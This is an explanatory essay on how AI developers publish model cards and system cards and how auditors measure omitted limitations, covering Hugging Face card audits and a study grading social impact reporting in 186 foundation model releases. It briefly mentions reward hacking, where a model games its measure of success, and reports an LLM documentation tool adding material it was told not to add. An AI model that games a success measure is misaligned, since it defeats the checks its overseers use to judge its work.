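# How AI Developers Report Capabilities and Leave Out Limitations

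## What AI developers publish, and how auditors measure what is left out

A company or research group that releases an artificial intelligence model (a program that has learned its behaviour from data) usually publishes its own account of what the model can do. This may be a page on a model-sharing website, a technical report of a hundred pages or more, a blog post, an advertisement or a filing with a regulator. Buyers, researchers and officials rely heavily on these accounts because testing a model independently takes time, money and expertise. Auditors who read these documents in bulk keep finding that developers report capabilities more often, and in more detail, than limitations, failures and unfavourable test results. *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025) similarly summarises engineering audits as finding that developers over-report performance and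 under-report risk. How much of this is concealment is harder to establish, and the answer depends on which document an auditor reads and what the auditor measures.

| Document | Who writes it | Main readers | Legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card: a short structured record of a model's uses, tests and limits | The engineers or researchers who trained the model | Engineers who may build on it | Usually none |
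| System card: a longer report on capability tests, safety tests and safeguards | The developer's safety and testing staff | Researchers, officials, business customers, the press | Long voluntary; some recent laws require safety disclosures |
| Launch post: the public announcement of a release | Product and communications staff | Customers and the press | None to publish; laws against deceptive selling apply |
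| Advertising | Marketing staff | Prospective buyers | None to publish; laws against deceptive selling apply |
| Regulatory filing | Lawyers, executives and compliance staff | A regulator and, for securities filings, investors | Compulsory, with penalties for misleading statements |

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) describes AI transparency as largely voluntary, unlike in industries where documentation is required by law and the requirement is enforced. That has begun to change for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) points to the European Union's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Consumer law, by contrast, mostly punishes false or misleading claims and seldom obliges a seller to volunteer a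 bad test result.

### From model card to system card

The model card began as a research proposal. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, asked developers to attach a record of one or two pages to every model they release, with nine sections:

- model details, such as the developer, version and licence
- intended use, including uses that are out of scope
- factors that may change performance: groups of people, instruments such as cameras, and environments
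- metrics, and the reasons for choosing them
- evaluation data
- training data
- quantitative analyses, with results for each factor and for combinations of factors
- ethical considerations
- caveats and recommendations

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposes nine sections for a model card, none of them titled "Limitations". Readers were meant to learn about a model's weaknesses from its test results, which developers would break down by group. In the first sample card, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, the share of "smiling" verdicts that were wrong was much higher for older men than for other groups. A second card covers two versions of a classifier for abusive comments and shows that the earlier version performed poorly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian".

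The format still lets the developer choose the factors, metrics and data. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's usefulness and accuracy depend on "the integrity of the creator(s)". They doubted that any standard could soon prevent misleading cards, and recommended outside audits and adversarial testing alongside the cards.

System cards grew from the observation that people use products, which contain much more than a model. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to an engine, which needs a chassis, wheels and steering to go anywhere. According to the paper, Meta formalised the idea, arguing that risk arises in the whole system of data, model and product. Meta's 22 system cards explain to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram rank the content they see.

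OpenAI and Anthropic use the same name for a different kind of document, a long technical report that accompanies a major model. OpenAI's 2025 card for GPT-5 covers attacks on the model by several outside organisations, biological risk, cybersecurity and deception. Anthropic's card for Claude 4.5, from the same year, includes investigations of reward hacking, where a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task. Google prefers "model card" for its Gemini models, and Microsoft publishes "Transparency Notes" that serve much the same purpose as a system card. Because the names vary, an auditor has to check what each document contains.

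### Why a limitation goes missing

If a reader finds no figure in a system card for how often the model repeats personal data from its training set, the developer may never have run the test, or may have disliked the result and withheld it. The developer may also have published the result in a form that few readers will find or understand, such as a remark that the model "can" leak data, a number deep in an appendix, or a score without the settings needed to interpret it.

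Auditors can grade a vague statement, but when a developer publishes nothing about a weakness, they can't tell whether it went untested or the result was withheld. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) allowed for this problem in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which covers 30 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with limited human involvement. They entered "None" where they could confirm that something did not exist, and "None found" where they could not find public information. They found no public information for 135 of 240 safety fields. Asking the companies resolved little, since only four of the 30 sent substantive comments when given four weeks to correct their entries.

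A developer may also publish missing results after a model's release. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues found in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) that OpenAI released GPT-3.5 without a report, and that the company's fairness results appeared about a year and a half later. A customer choosing a model on release day could not have known whether OpenAI had already run those tests.

Developers could remove some of the ambiguity by stating what they did not test. Mitchell and colleagues asked developers to list the factors likely to matter, list the factors they tested, and explain any difference. In the smile-detector card, they named race and skin type as likely sources of error and wrote that their test had not captured either. Preregistration, a public record of a planned test made before anyone runs it, would also help because it lets outsiders notice when a result fails to appear. In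 *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) looked for preregistration links across 635 benchmarks (standard tests that allow comparison between models) and found none, though their format was new and few developers had had time to adopt it.

Full safety sections can also mislead. Safetywashing means giving an impression of safety through statements or metrics that show little about actual safety. *Safetywashing* (2024) describes how this can happen even when every reported number is accurate. Scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general capability, so a developer can get a better score just by training a larger model, then advertise it as progress on safety. The paper recommends that new safety benchmarks include a measure of how closely their scores track capability.

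### Completeness, depth and accuracy

The dispute is about whether a document is candid, meaning that it reports what its author knows to be unfavourable, and does so specifically enough to affect a reader's decision. Audits assess candour indirectly by measuring completeness, depth or accuracy.

Auditors measure completeness by counting how many expected items are present. Wan and colleagues score companies against 100 indicators, each with a definition and notes on what would satisfy it. Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025), in *Model Cards Revisited*, marked 43 requirements as present or absent in guidelines, documentation frameworks and ten actual model cards. The method is simple and makes comparison easy, but some items can be very easy to satisfy. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the first edition of the index that Wan and colleagues continue, attributed some high scores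 to "very generous" indicators, one of which a company could satisfy just by describing limitations. Deciding whether an item is present also takes some judgement, because developers label the same kind of information differently. In 100 model cards, Mamirov and colleagues found information about usage under 97 different headings.

Some audits grade how detailed a disclosure is instead of only marking it present or absent. In their social impact study, Reuel and colleagues gave 0 where a developer reported no evaluation and 1 for a vague mention, such as a sentence saying the model can exhibit a certain bias. They gave 2 for a concrete score with little explanation of method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result in context. Mamirov and colleagues used three grades (detailed, mentioned, absent) and, for a further set of 50 models, had three language models vote on each grade. The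 whole exercise cost less than $3, which helps explain the appeal of such audits.

Auditors can use a depth scale to spot boilerplate, but not selective reporting. A developer that runs ten tests and publishes only the three best in full detail earns top marks for all three. A detailed account can also describe an unsound evaluation, and Reuel and colleagues state that they assessed whether developers reported on their evaluations, not the quality of those evaluations.

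Accuracy checks compare a published claim with an independent test. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites earlier research on model reuse that found a significant gap between providers' performance claims and results in independent deployments. However, these checks are rarely possible. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel and colleagues assembled about 102,000 published results and found that 98.2% of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party.

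Where several parties reported results, the rate of disagreement depended on the unit of comparison. Scores differed by more than 5% in 7.2% of the pairings with several reporters, but in 94 of the 181 groups that compared different organisations' results on the same metric. These differences do not prove that anyone misreported, because test settings affect scores. They are also hard to investigate, because few of the settings are published. For 180 pairings with results from both the developer and an outsider, developers had supplied none of the basic settings needed to rerun the tests, and outsiders had supplied 16.6% of them.

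Outsiders can check a document's accuracy only where it makes a testable claim, and "performance may vary" is too vague to refute. They can still look for weaknesses the developer didn't mention. Finding one shows that the document left out something unfavourable, but not that the developer knew about it.

Evidence of what a developer knew has to come from inside the company, through test reports, court documents, former employees or interviews. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) ranks what companies could share with outside evaluators, from bare assertions about internal test runs, including conflicting results, up to full internal reports and transcripts of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). Detailed transcripts may contain hazardous information, so the paper suggests redacting them or restricting access.

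Interviews are easier to obtain but provide weaker evidence. The interviewers for the social impact study had prepared a question about evaluations that a company had run internally but not reported. One participant, from a for-profit company, said that companies don't disclose their environmental impact because they "don't want to make themselves look bad". This suggests a motive, but it is a remark about the industry and does not identify any withheld result.

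Completeness and depth describe only the document itself. Accuracy checks and inside evidence bear directly on candour because auditors can use them to compare the document with the system's behaviour or the developer's knowledge.

### An invented translation model

A hypothetical developer releases a model that translates between English and twelve other languages. Its one-page card reports translation quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for the overlap between a machine translation and a human one. An auditor codes six items on the 0–3 depth scale.

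| Item | Wording on the card | Present? | Depth | Independent test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | "BLEU 38, averaged over 12 languages", with test set and settings | Yes | 3 | Agrees |
| Speed | "900 words a second", with hardware and settings | Yes | 3 | Agrees |
| Long documents | "BLEU 36 on texts over 5,000 words", with test set and settings | Yes | 3 | Agrees |
| Weaker languages | "Quality may vary by language" | Yes | 1 | Nothing to check |
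| Typical errors | "Output may contain errors" | Yes | 1 | Nothing to check |
| Unsuitable uses | "Use human review for important texts" | Yes | 1 | Nothing to check |

Completeness is 6 out of 6, average depth is 2 out of 3, and every claim specific enough to test holds up. Then a hospital tries the model and finds that it has a BLEU score of 12 for Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, and drops the word "not" from one dosage instruction in fifteen.

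The published average of 38 was correct, since eleven languages averaged 40.4 and Tigrinya scored 12. The developer must have had the Tigrinya score to calculate that average, but it printed "quality may vary" instead. It is unusual for a document to reveal that a result was withheld. Mitchell and colleagues' format would have exposed the omission, because it calls for scores by group and specifically mentions BLEU for translation systems.

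The missing "not" is more typical. The card would read the same whether the developer knew about the fault or had never looked for it. If an internal report from the month before release records the fault, the developer withheld a dangerous result and the card fails badly on candour, but if nobody looked, the problem was inadequate testing.

### Comparing like with like

Showing that developers favour good news requires comparing capability items with limitation items in the same document and by the same standard. The invented card has no gap in completeness, with three items out of three on each side, but it has a gap of 3 to 1 in depth.

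Other comparisons can create a false gap or hide a real one. If an auditor compares one company's launch post with another's system card, the differences may reflect the documents' purposes as well as the companies' habits. Requiring a benchmark score for a capability but accepting any mention of a limitation applies two standards. Counting neutral facts, such as hardware and licence details, as favourable claims also distorts the comparison.

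The measured imbalance also depends on which unfavourable items an auditor counts. In the 2023 index, companies averaged 62% on capability indicators and 60% on limitations, but scored considerably lower on risks and mitigations. An auditor could therefore report a trivial imbalance by comparing capabilities only with limitations, or a large one by comparing them with risks and mitigations.

Mamirov and colleagues allow a fairer comparison because they graded every category in the same 100 cards on one scale. Developers often mentioned limitations but rarely described them in depth, whereas evaluation metrics were among the items they most consistently documented in detail. Puhlfürß and colleagues found that nearly all of their ten cards described intended uses, but fewer discussed limitations or inappropriate uses at all. The sample is small, and five of the cards came from a pool that earlier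 studies had praised, so ordinary cards may well be less complete.

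## Model cards on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is the easiest place to study ordinary model cards. The company's website lets anyone publish a trained model for others to download. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) counted 1.86 million models there and calls the site the largest public repository of its kind. Each model's page displays a text file from the uploader under the label "Model Card", whatever the file contains. *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2023) noted that Hugging Face did not check the content or structure of these files at publication.

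Hugging Face offers a template with sections for uses, training, evaluation and environmental impact, and one called "Bias, Risks, and Limitations". *Responsible AI in Open Ecosystems* (Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, 2024) reports that the guidance calls for a "sociotechnical expert" to write the risk section with the developer, after working through the training data, test results and intended uses. Someone working alone, such as a student uploading a class project, has to fill both roles.

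Large audits are possible because the cards are public, share a rough structure and can be downloaded in bulk through the site's programming interface. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* collected the full text of every card, using one request per model. There are too many cards to read individually, so the largest studies count headings and keywords, which can show a lot about how complete the cards are but very little about how candid they are.

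### The 2022 baseline

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined all 74,970 models that were on Hugging Face on 1 October 2022. Only 32,111 (42.8%) had a model card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

Uploaders choose their own section names, so Liang and colleagues sorted sections by keywords in the headings and text. For example, they classified a section that mentioned CO2 as environmental impact. Their method assigned a category to 89.51% of sections, which they took as evidence that it was reliable. But that figure doesn't show how many of the categories were correct.

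| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most-downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

These figures are weaker evidence that developers hide weaknesses than people often assume. The training section mostly holds neutral facts that an uploader already has, such as software settings and the name of the dataset. The evaluation section is where a developer would present a model's strengths, yet across all cards uploaders filled it in slightly less often than the limitations section. They filled in evaluation more often only for the 100 most-downloaded models, by 47% to 39%. Cards in 2022 averaged 191 words, and the typical one was a short technical note with little information about performance of any kind.

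Where model cards for the top 1,000 models had a limitations section, it was fairly long, at around 150 words. About 30% of limitations sections discussed flaws in the training data and 27% discussed flaws in the model. Some of the content was useful, such as a warning that a summarising model may ignore anything after the first 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). Some consisted of disclaimers, for instance that a model is for demonstration only, which may protect the developer but don't tell the reader what goes wrong. Disclaimers appeared in 11.6% of all limitations sections but in 89.2% of those for the top 100 models.

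The study also found that limitations sections were becoming rarer, by about 0.3 percentage points a week after accounting for model type. Liang and colleagues interpreted this as growing reluctance to discuss limitations. But the number of models on the site was doubling every 22 weeks, and their regression did not account for who was uploading them. An influx of casual users would have produced the same decline without anyone becoming more reluctant.

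### What later audits found

Two studies repeated the exercise on much larger collections in mid-2024. Chakraborti and colleagues examined 456,545 models that were ready to use. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) searched 461,181 cards for headings about risks, limitations, bias, ethics, misuse and similar topics. Smaller audits have since examined more selective samples.

| Audit | Sample | What the auditors counted | Limitations or risks | Evaluation |
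|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 32,111 cards, October 2022 | Keywords in headings or text | 17.4% | 15.4% |
| Chakraborti and colleagues | 456,545 usable models, June 2024 | Sections with real content, after removing template text | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Rao and colleagues | 461,181 cards, July 2024 | Risk-related sections | 14% | Not reported |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 cards, 2025 | Any mention | About 65% for safety evaluation, 60% for bias | Over 90% |
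| *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* | 500 most-downloaded models, January 2026 | Safety-specific fields | 75.2% | Not reported |

The apparent fall in the limitations column from 17.4% to 14% could easily come from the different search rules, so it isn't reliable evidence of a trend. Chakraborti and colleagues also counted models with no card as having no risk section, whereas Liang and colleagues left them out.

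The choice of sample matters even more. Mamirov and colleagues found evaluation metrics in over 90% of their 100 cards, about six times the rate in the 2022 baseline. They chose cards to cover different types, sizes and uses of model, and those cards were probably much better kept than cards on the site as a whole. Their depth grades are still the most useful evidence here, and they were low for limitations, bias and safety.

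Chakraborti and colleagues found the clearest imbalance across the whole site, with evaluations appearing about seven times as often as risks. Part of that gap may come from their method, which counted evaluations in either the card's text or its machine-readable header but counted risks only in the text. I would be surprised if this explained the whole gap, but nobody has measured how much it explains.

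### How sections fill up without new information

About nine in ten of the risk sections that Chakraborti and colleagues found in model cards had nothing in them from the developer. They found a risk heading for 21.6% of usable models, but only 2.2% were left after they removed sections that held only template or automatically generated text. Some training tools create a card from the Hugging Face template and leave "More information needed" under the headings that nobody has filled in. A simple search for headings would have counted these models as having a risk section.

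Rao and colleagues found risk-related sections in 64,116 model cards on Hugging Face, but 96% of these sections were exact duplicates of the section in another card. Keeping one copy of each left 2,672 distinct texts, or roughly one for every 170 cards on the site.

Some of this copying is reasonable. Many uploads are modified versions of an existing "base" model, and *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) notes that their cards often extend the base model's card. A model built on BERT, an older language model from Google, may well inherit its biases, and repeating the warning about them is better than dropping it. But copied text doesn't describe what the modification changed. If someone retrains a general chatbot on medical questions, the original card won't show how often the new version gets a dose wrong.

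Software can generate a section of a model card well when it has measured what the section reports. Of the 639 environmental impact sections in the 2022 baseline, 542 came from two model-building tools that recorded training emissions and wrote them into the card. Limitations sections are harder to generate because the software usually has no test results to report.

Toma and colleagues encountered this problem with two tools based on large language models. The first rearranged 48 long, popular cards into a standard template. It was instructed to add nothing, but it added or misread material in 147 of 1,440 subsections. The subsections on ethical considerations and intended users were affected most often, in 15 cards each. In ten cards, the tool pasted the template's description of the ethics section into the card as if it were content. It also added broad claims about safety practices to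 the card for one DeepSeek model.

Their second tool wrote new cards for the same models from research papers and other project files. A panel of language models judged 26 of the 48 cards entirely correct. The tool had to write "Insufficient information" where the files did not support an answer. It did better than the human authors on several technical items, such as how the training data had been prepared, but it left the caveats subsection empty in 12 cards, compared with three of the human-written ones. This difference suggests that developers leave some of what they know about a model's weaknesses out of the files, so the tool can't recover it.

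### Volunteers, companies and popular models

About 87% of the usable models in Chakraborti and colleagues' study came from individual accounts, and only 5.46% had been built into an app on the site. Many of these uploaders are hobbyists, students or people adapting someone else's model. They may never have tested their models for bias or failure, and they often have nothing to sell. Hugging Face's user research also found that the limitations section was among the hardest to write. When such an uploader leaves that section empty, it is therefore weak evidence of a commercial motive, and these uploaders make up most of any count of the whole site.

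Comparing companies with other developers is a better test of commercial motive, and the results are mixed. Bhat and colleagues compared 132 documents by hand, using 22 yes-or-no questions. Company cards scored highest on 11 questions, while Hugging Face cards did worse than other sources on most of them. One of the most candid cards came from the chipmaker Nvidia, for a program that detects people in images. It lists problems with objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, objects more than 20% hidden, and dark lighting. In another card, a company said only that it had tried to avoid bias by leaving out demographic data. However, the researchers found the company cards by searching for "model card", so companies that published nothing were left out of the average.

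Chakraborti and colleagues also found that companies, universities and non-profits documented risks more often than the average account. For companies, this difference disappeared when a regression on about 7,100 models controlled for team size, model size and other differences. Among 789 models on a popular Hugging Face leaderboard, company accounts had about 81% lower odds of documenting risks, other things being equal. Each standard deviation of extra accuracy was also associated with 53.4% lower odds of having a risk section.

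This is the best evidence from Hugging Face for something like a competitive motive. Leaderboards rank models by a single score, so a developer near the top gains attention without documenting risks. But the study is observational and covers only models with unusually complete public data, and its authors say it can't establish cause. In the larger sample, the odds of documenting risks were about two and a half times as high for developers who reported an evaluation as for those who didn't.

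Differences between companies are also evidence against a simple commercial explanation. In the audit of the 500 most-downloaded models, cards from Meta and Google contained many more safety-related keywords than cards for Qwen, the model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, though all three are large companies with products to promote. The auditors attribute the pattern to each developer's documentation habits. Their keyword counts don't distinguish a test result from a vague warning, and they leave out anything a company puts in a separate system card.

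Well-known models seem to have fuller cards than obscure ones, but extra downloads may make little difference once a model is well known. In the 2022 baseline, cards for the top 100 models were more than twice as likely as the average card to have a limitations section. However, Bhat and colleagues found no significant difference between the top 100 and the next 270, and in the 2026 audit, downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in safety keywords.

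### Do fuller cards attract users?

Uploaders would have a reason to keep their cards short if fuller cards lost them users. Liang and colleagues tested part of this idea by adding cards to 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. A co-author who worked at Hugging Face wrote the new cards, which averaged 597 words and took about 40 minutes each.

The researchers published 26 cards in one week of November 2022 and 16 the following week. They compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, using 92 similar models without new cards as a control group. This design, called difference-in-differences, removes changes that affect both groups equally, such as a general rise in traffic.

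Downloads in the second batch rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the control group showed no significant change. In the first and larger batch, downloads rose by 2.2% for models with new cards and 2.4% for the controls, so the new cards showed no effect. The paper suggests that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This is not very convincing, because the holiday fell within three weeks of both batches and would also have affected the controls.

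The experiment is only modestly better evidence that adding cards increases downloads than a correlation between long cards and downloads would be. The paper reports that the researchers sampled the control models at random, but not that they assigned the new cards at random. The groups were small, and the two results are inconsistent. Hugging Face also uses information from cards to index models for search, so a new card could bring in users who never read it.

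The main problem with using these results to study omitted limitations is that the researchers added whole cards. They did not compare a card that described serious limitations with an otherwise identical card that left them out. The results give uploaders no reason to fear documentation in general, but they can't show whether describing limitations frankly drives users away.

### Prompting authors to write more

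Bhat and colleagues tried to influence developers while they were still building a model. Their tool, DocML, adds a panel to JupyterLab, a program in which many data scientists write and run code. The panel lists the expected sections of a model card, explains each one and links to good examples. It also connects sections to the relevant code and warns the author about empty sections before exporting the card.

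In a laboratory study, 16 participants worked on a model with a deliberately poor card, and half of them used the DocML tool. Three of those eight added something about ethics, such as the model's use of race as an input, and none of the other eight did. The difference is encouraging, but if three of the 16 would have raised ethics even without the tool, chance alone would put all three in the DocML group one time in ten.

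DocML did not help people find mistakes. The researchers had planted three inconsistencies between the card and the code. Participants with DocML made nine corrections in total, and those without it made ten. The researchers caution that they had just reminded everyone about model cards, so the study provides little evidence of how well prompts would work in ordinary use.

Rao and colleagues built RiskRAG, a tool that drafts the risk section of a model card. It finds similar models, collects risks from their cards and from a database of 649 real AI incidents, and uses a language model to match these risks to likely uses. In a study with 50 developers, 74% preferred its report to an ordinary card. In a second study, developers, designers and media professionals chose models more cautiously and gave better arguments for their choices when they had RiskRAG's report.

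Readers evidently want specific risks and can use them. But a risk borrowed from a similar model is a prediction that may be untested on this one. If uploaders published such drafts unchanged, their model cards would score much higher for completeness in audits, even though the developers had disclosed nothing new. Rao and colleagues present the tool as an aid for developers, who would still need to check its output.

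### Changing the template

Researchers disagree about whether a better template should be longer or shorter. Puhlfürß and colleagues propose basing a revised card on their 43 ethical requirements, and suggest that the original format may have encouraged thin answers by putting a vaguely defined ethics section near the end. Chakraborti and colleagues worry that the existing guidance already overwhelms small teams, and recommend telling them which items matter most. Mamirov and colleagues fall in between, proposing 20 to 30 essential fields in a machine-readable format. Many uploaders work alone, so a short list of priorities seems more realistic for most of the site, with fuller requirements for large developers.

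*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* proposes a separate safety card, in which developers would mainly state which earlier models and AI-generated data shaped their model, and describe its known failures and observed behaviour under realistic attempts at misuse. A general warning such as "May generate harmful content" would no longer be enough. The paper accepts that developers could still choose what to disclose, and suggests outside audits and checks by the hosting platform. A platform could start with the easiest check, which is to treat a section that says "More information needed" as incomplete.

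## Social impact testing in 186 model release reports

Most Hugging Face accounts belong to individuals, so audits of the site reveal little about the companies and institutes that train the largest models. Reuel and colleagues graded the social impact testing that 54 such developers reported when releasing 186 foundation models between 2018 and September 2025. They then compared these reports with evaluations published after release, mostly by academics and other outsiders. The release reports scored low, and their coverage of environmental impact fell sharply. The gap between developers' and outsiders' scores, the study's headline finding, is harder to interpret because the researchers selected the two groups of sources differently.

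### How the researchers graded the reports

For each release, the researchers gathered the developer's technical report, model or system card, blog posts and press releases, and treated them as one report. A company therefore lost nothing by putting its bias results in a blog post instead of a card. They graded each report on seven dimensions:

- bias and representational harm, such as stereotypes about a social group
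- sensitive content, such as hate speech, violence and culturally offensive material
- disparate performance, meaning worse results for some groups, languages or accents
- environmental costs, such as energy use and carbon emissions
- privacy, including leaks of personal or copyrighted training data
- the financial cost of building and running the model
- data and content moderation labour, meaning the pay and conditions of people who label training data or screen harmful material

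These invented statements about privacy illustrate the study's 0–3 depth scale, on which a purely generic statement counts as no evaluation.

| Grade | Example |
|---|---|
| 0 | "We take privacy seriously." |
| 1 | "The model may sometimes repeat personal data." |
| 2 | "The model scored 97% on a standard privacy benchmark." |
| 3 | "Given the first 50 words of 10,000 training passages, the model completed 0.4% word for word", followed by the settings and what the test would miss |

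The rules for environmental and financial costs were more lenient. A developer earned a score of 1 for giving technical details from which a reader could estimate the cost, such as the type of chip and the training time, so a report could score on environmental costs without mentioning the environment.

Three of the seven dimensions (environment, money and labour) concern how a developer builds and runs a model, not how the model behaves. A company that keeps its training budget secret may be protecting commercial information rather than hiding a fault. The study also left out biological weapons and other dangerous capabilities, so a developer could publish a long system card on those subjects and still score close to zero. The study did not grade capability results either, so its figures alone can't show that developers describe capabilities in more detail than social impacts.

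### Differences between developers

No developer averaged even half of the maximum score. These are the averages for eight of the better-known ones:

| Developer | Releases | Bias | Sensitive content | Environment | Privacy | All seven dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 8 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 2.75 | 0.50 | 1.18 |
| Google | 15 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 1.13 | 1.17 |
| Cohere | 6 | 1.83 | 1.67 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 1.00 |
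| DeepSeek | 5 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| OpenAI | 17 | 1.47 | 1.29 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 1.22 | 1.33 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| Mistral | 11 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| xAI | 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Meta ranked first because of its environmental reporting. On the other six dimensions it averaged about 0.92, behind Google at 1.20 and Cohere at 1.11. Ten of the 54 developers scored zero on all seven dimensions. Most of those ten had only one release in the sample, but xAI and the Chinese company iFLYTEK had three each.

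Non-profits and companies scored about the same, at 0.56 each, which suggests that commercial pressure doesn't explain most of the missing reporting. The 12 non-profit releases had more detail on environmental impact but less on bias and sensitive content. One interviewee suggested that non-profits test less widely because they have less money. Academic developers averaged 0.77, though from only eight releases, and government-affiliated developers averaged 0.36.

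Moderation labour had the worst coverage, with 15 of the 186 release reports (8.06%) mentioning it. In 2026, Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies and civil society groups, similarly found that model providers had warned about risks to entry-level jobs but had published no research on worker abuse or how they source labour.

### The decline in environmental and bias reporting

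The researchers report that developers' coverage has declined over time, especially on environmental costs and bias. Their quarterly averages fluctuate because some quarters had only a few releases, so the table shows yearly averages weighted by the number of releases. It omits releases from before 2022 because there were only ten.

| Year | Releases | Environment | Bias | Sensitive content | All seven dimensions |
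|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 1.59 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.42 |

Reporting on environmental impact fell sharply, but not steadily. The study dates the decline to after the third quarter of 2023, but the average had already dropped to 0.50 by then. It recovered to 0.79 at the end of 2024 before falling again. Reporting on bias fell less, and coverage of sensitive content hardly changed until 2025.

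The last two quarters studied make it hard to describe the overall trend as a simple decline. The average across all seven dimensions fell to 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025, the lowest for any quarter with more than one release, then rose to 0.66 in the third, the highest since early 2024. In the third quarter, bias reporting rose from 0.32 to 1.09 and privacy from zero to 0.64, while environmental reporting fell further, from 0.27 to 0.18. That quarter had only 11 releases, so a few thorough reports could account for the recovery. The data end there and don't show whether the recovery lasted.

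A yearly average can also fall because less thorough developers have entered the market. Tracking each developer over time avoids that problem, and the researchers did this for several companies. Meta scored 3 for bias on OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, then 1 on Llama 3, 0 on Llama 3.2 and 3.3, and 1 on Llama 4. This is good evidence that Meta itself became less forthcoming about bias. But it scored 3 for environmental costs on every model except Llama 3, so it contributed little to the decline in environmental reporting.

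Google reported more about environmental costs for Gemma, its family of downloadable models, than for Gemini, which customers can use only through Google's services. The first two generations of Gemma scored 2 and the third scored 1, while Gemini 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5 all scored 0. Across the whole sample, developers of downloadable models tended to give more detail on environmental and financial costs, though the environmental result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Part of this difference may come from the lenient rule for costs, since developers who release a model for others to run often list the hardware.

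### Testing the gap with outside evaluators

The study's best-known figures are its average grades of 0.77 for developers' own reporting and 2.64 for third-party evaluations. These come from the version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, which used 248 post-release sources. The first version, from November 2025, used 183 such sources and had almost the same averages, 0.72 and 2.62.

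The researchers also ran a regression that controlled for country, developer, type of organisation and year. On six of the seven dimensions, the odds of a higher grade were between about 9 and 107 times lower for a developer's report than for an outsider's. The seventh, moderation labour, had too little outside work for a useful comparison. The gap remained when the researchers checked for strict and lenient graders.

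But the regression can't correct for how each source entered the sample. A developer's report was included because the developer had released a model, and it received a grade on all seven dimensions, with a zero for every omission. Outside papers were included because they reported an evaluation, and they were graded only on what they covered. For example, a university paper that tested a model for bias but ignored its carbon emissions received a grade for bias and no zero for emissions. The search for outside papers also kept mainly peer-reviewed work, and reviewers usually insist on a description of the method. Almost any sample chosen this way would score well above 2.

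The average of 0.77 also covers more than release reports. Industry release reports average only 0.56, and weighting the quarterly figures gives about 0.55 for all 186 reports. Evaluations that developers published later probably explain the difference. The appendix lists 1,302 developer grades from release reports (186 times seven) and another 191 from later publications. If the 0.77 combines the two, the later grades must average about 2.3. The same calculation with the first version's average of 0.72 gives about 1.9.

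Those later evaluations are much more comparable to the outside papers, since both were included in the sample for having tested something. Comparing these two groups shrinks the gap from nearly two points to between a third and three-quarters of a point. This is a rough estimate from a small number of grades, but it suggests that when developers choose to publish a test, they can describe it almost as thoroughly as outsiders do.

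The individual grades for 20 Google and Meta releases support a similar conclusion. Excluding zeros, which mark omissions, raises their average from 1.11 to 1.87. Omissions therefore account for about half of the gap between the releases' average and the outsiders' 2.64, and thinner descriptions could account for the rest. Google and Meta had the two highest company averages, so other developers' non-zero grades may be lower.

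Outside evaluations could have a high average and still leave gaps, because they concentrated on popular models such as GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3, and models that no outsider tested did not lower the average. EvalEval, the research coalition that produced the study, warns in the guide to a later reporting tool that "Absence of a result is not evidence of safety." It also estimates there that only about 3% of the scores in its collection, which includes both developers' and outsiders' results, have complete documentation of the test set-up. The 2.64 average may therefore reflect the kind of outside work the study sampled more than the usual quality of outside testing.

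Even a fair comparison would measure only how much detail the reports give. When Meta's bias grade fell from 3 to 1, its results may have improved, worsened or stayed the same.

### What people in the field said

The grades can't show why developers left things out, so the researchers interviewed ten people in September and October 2025. Five worked at for-profit companies, two at non-profits, two at universities and one at a civil society organisation. The researchers found them through professional contacts and referrals, and one researcher chose the quotations.

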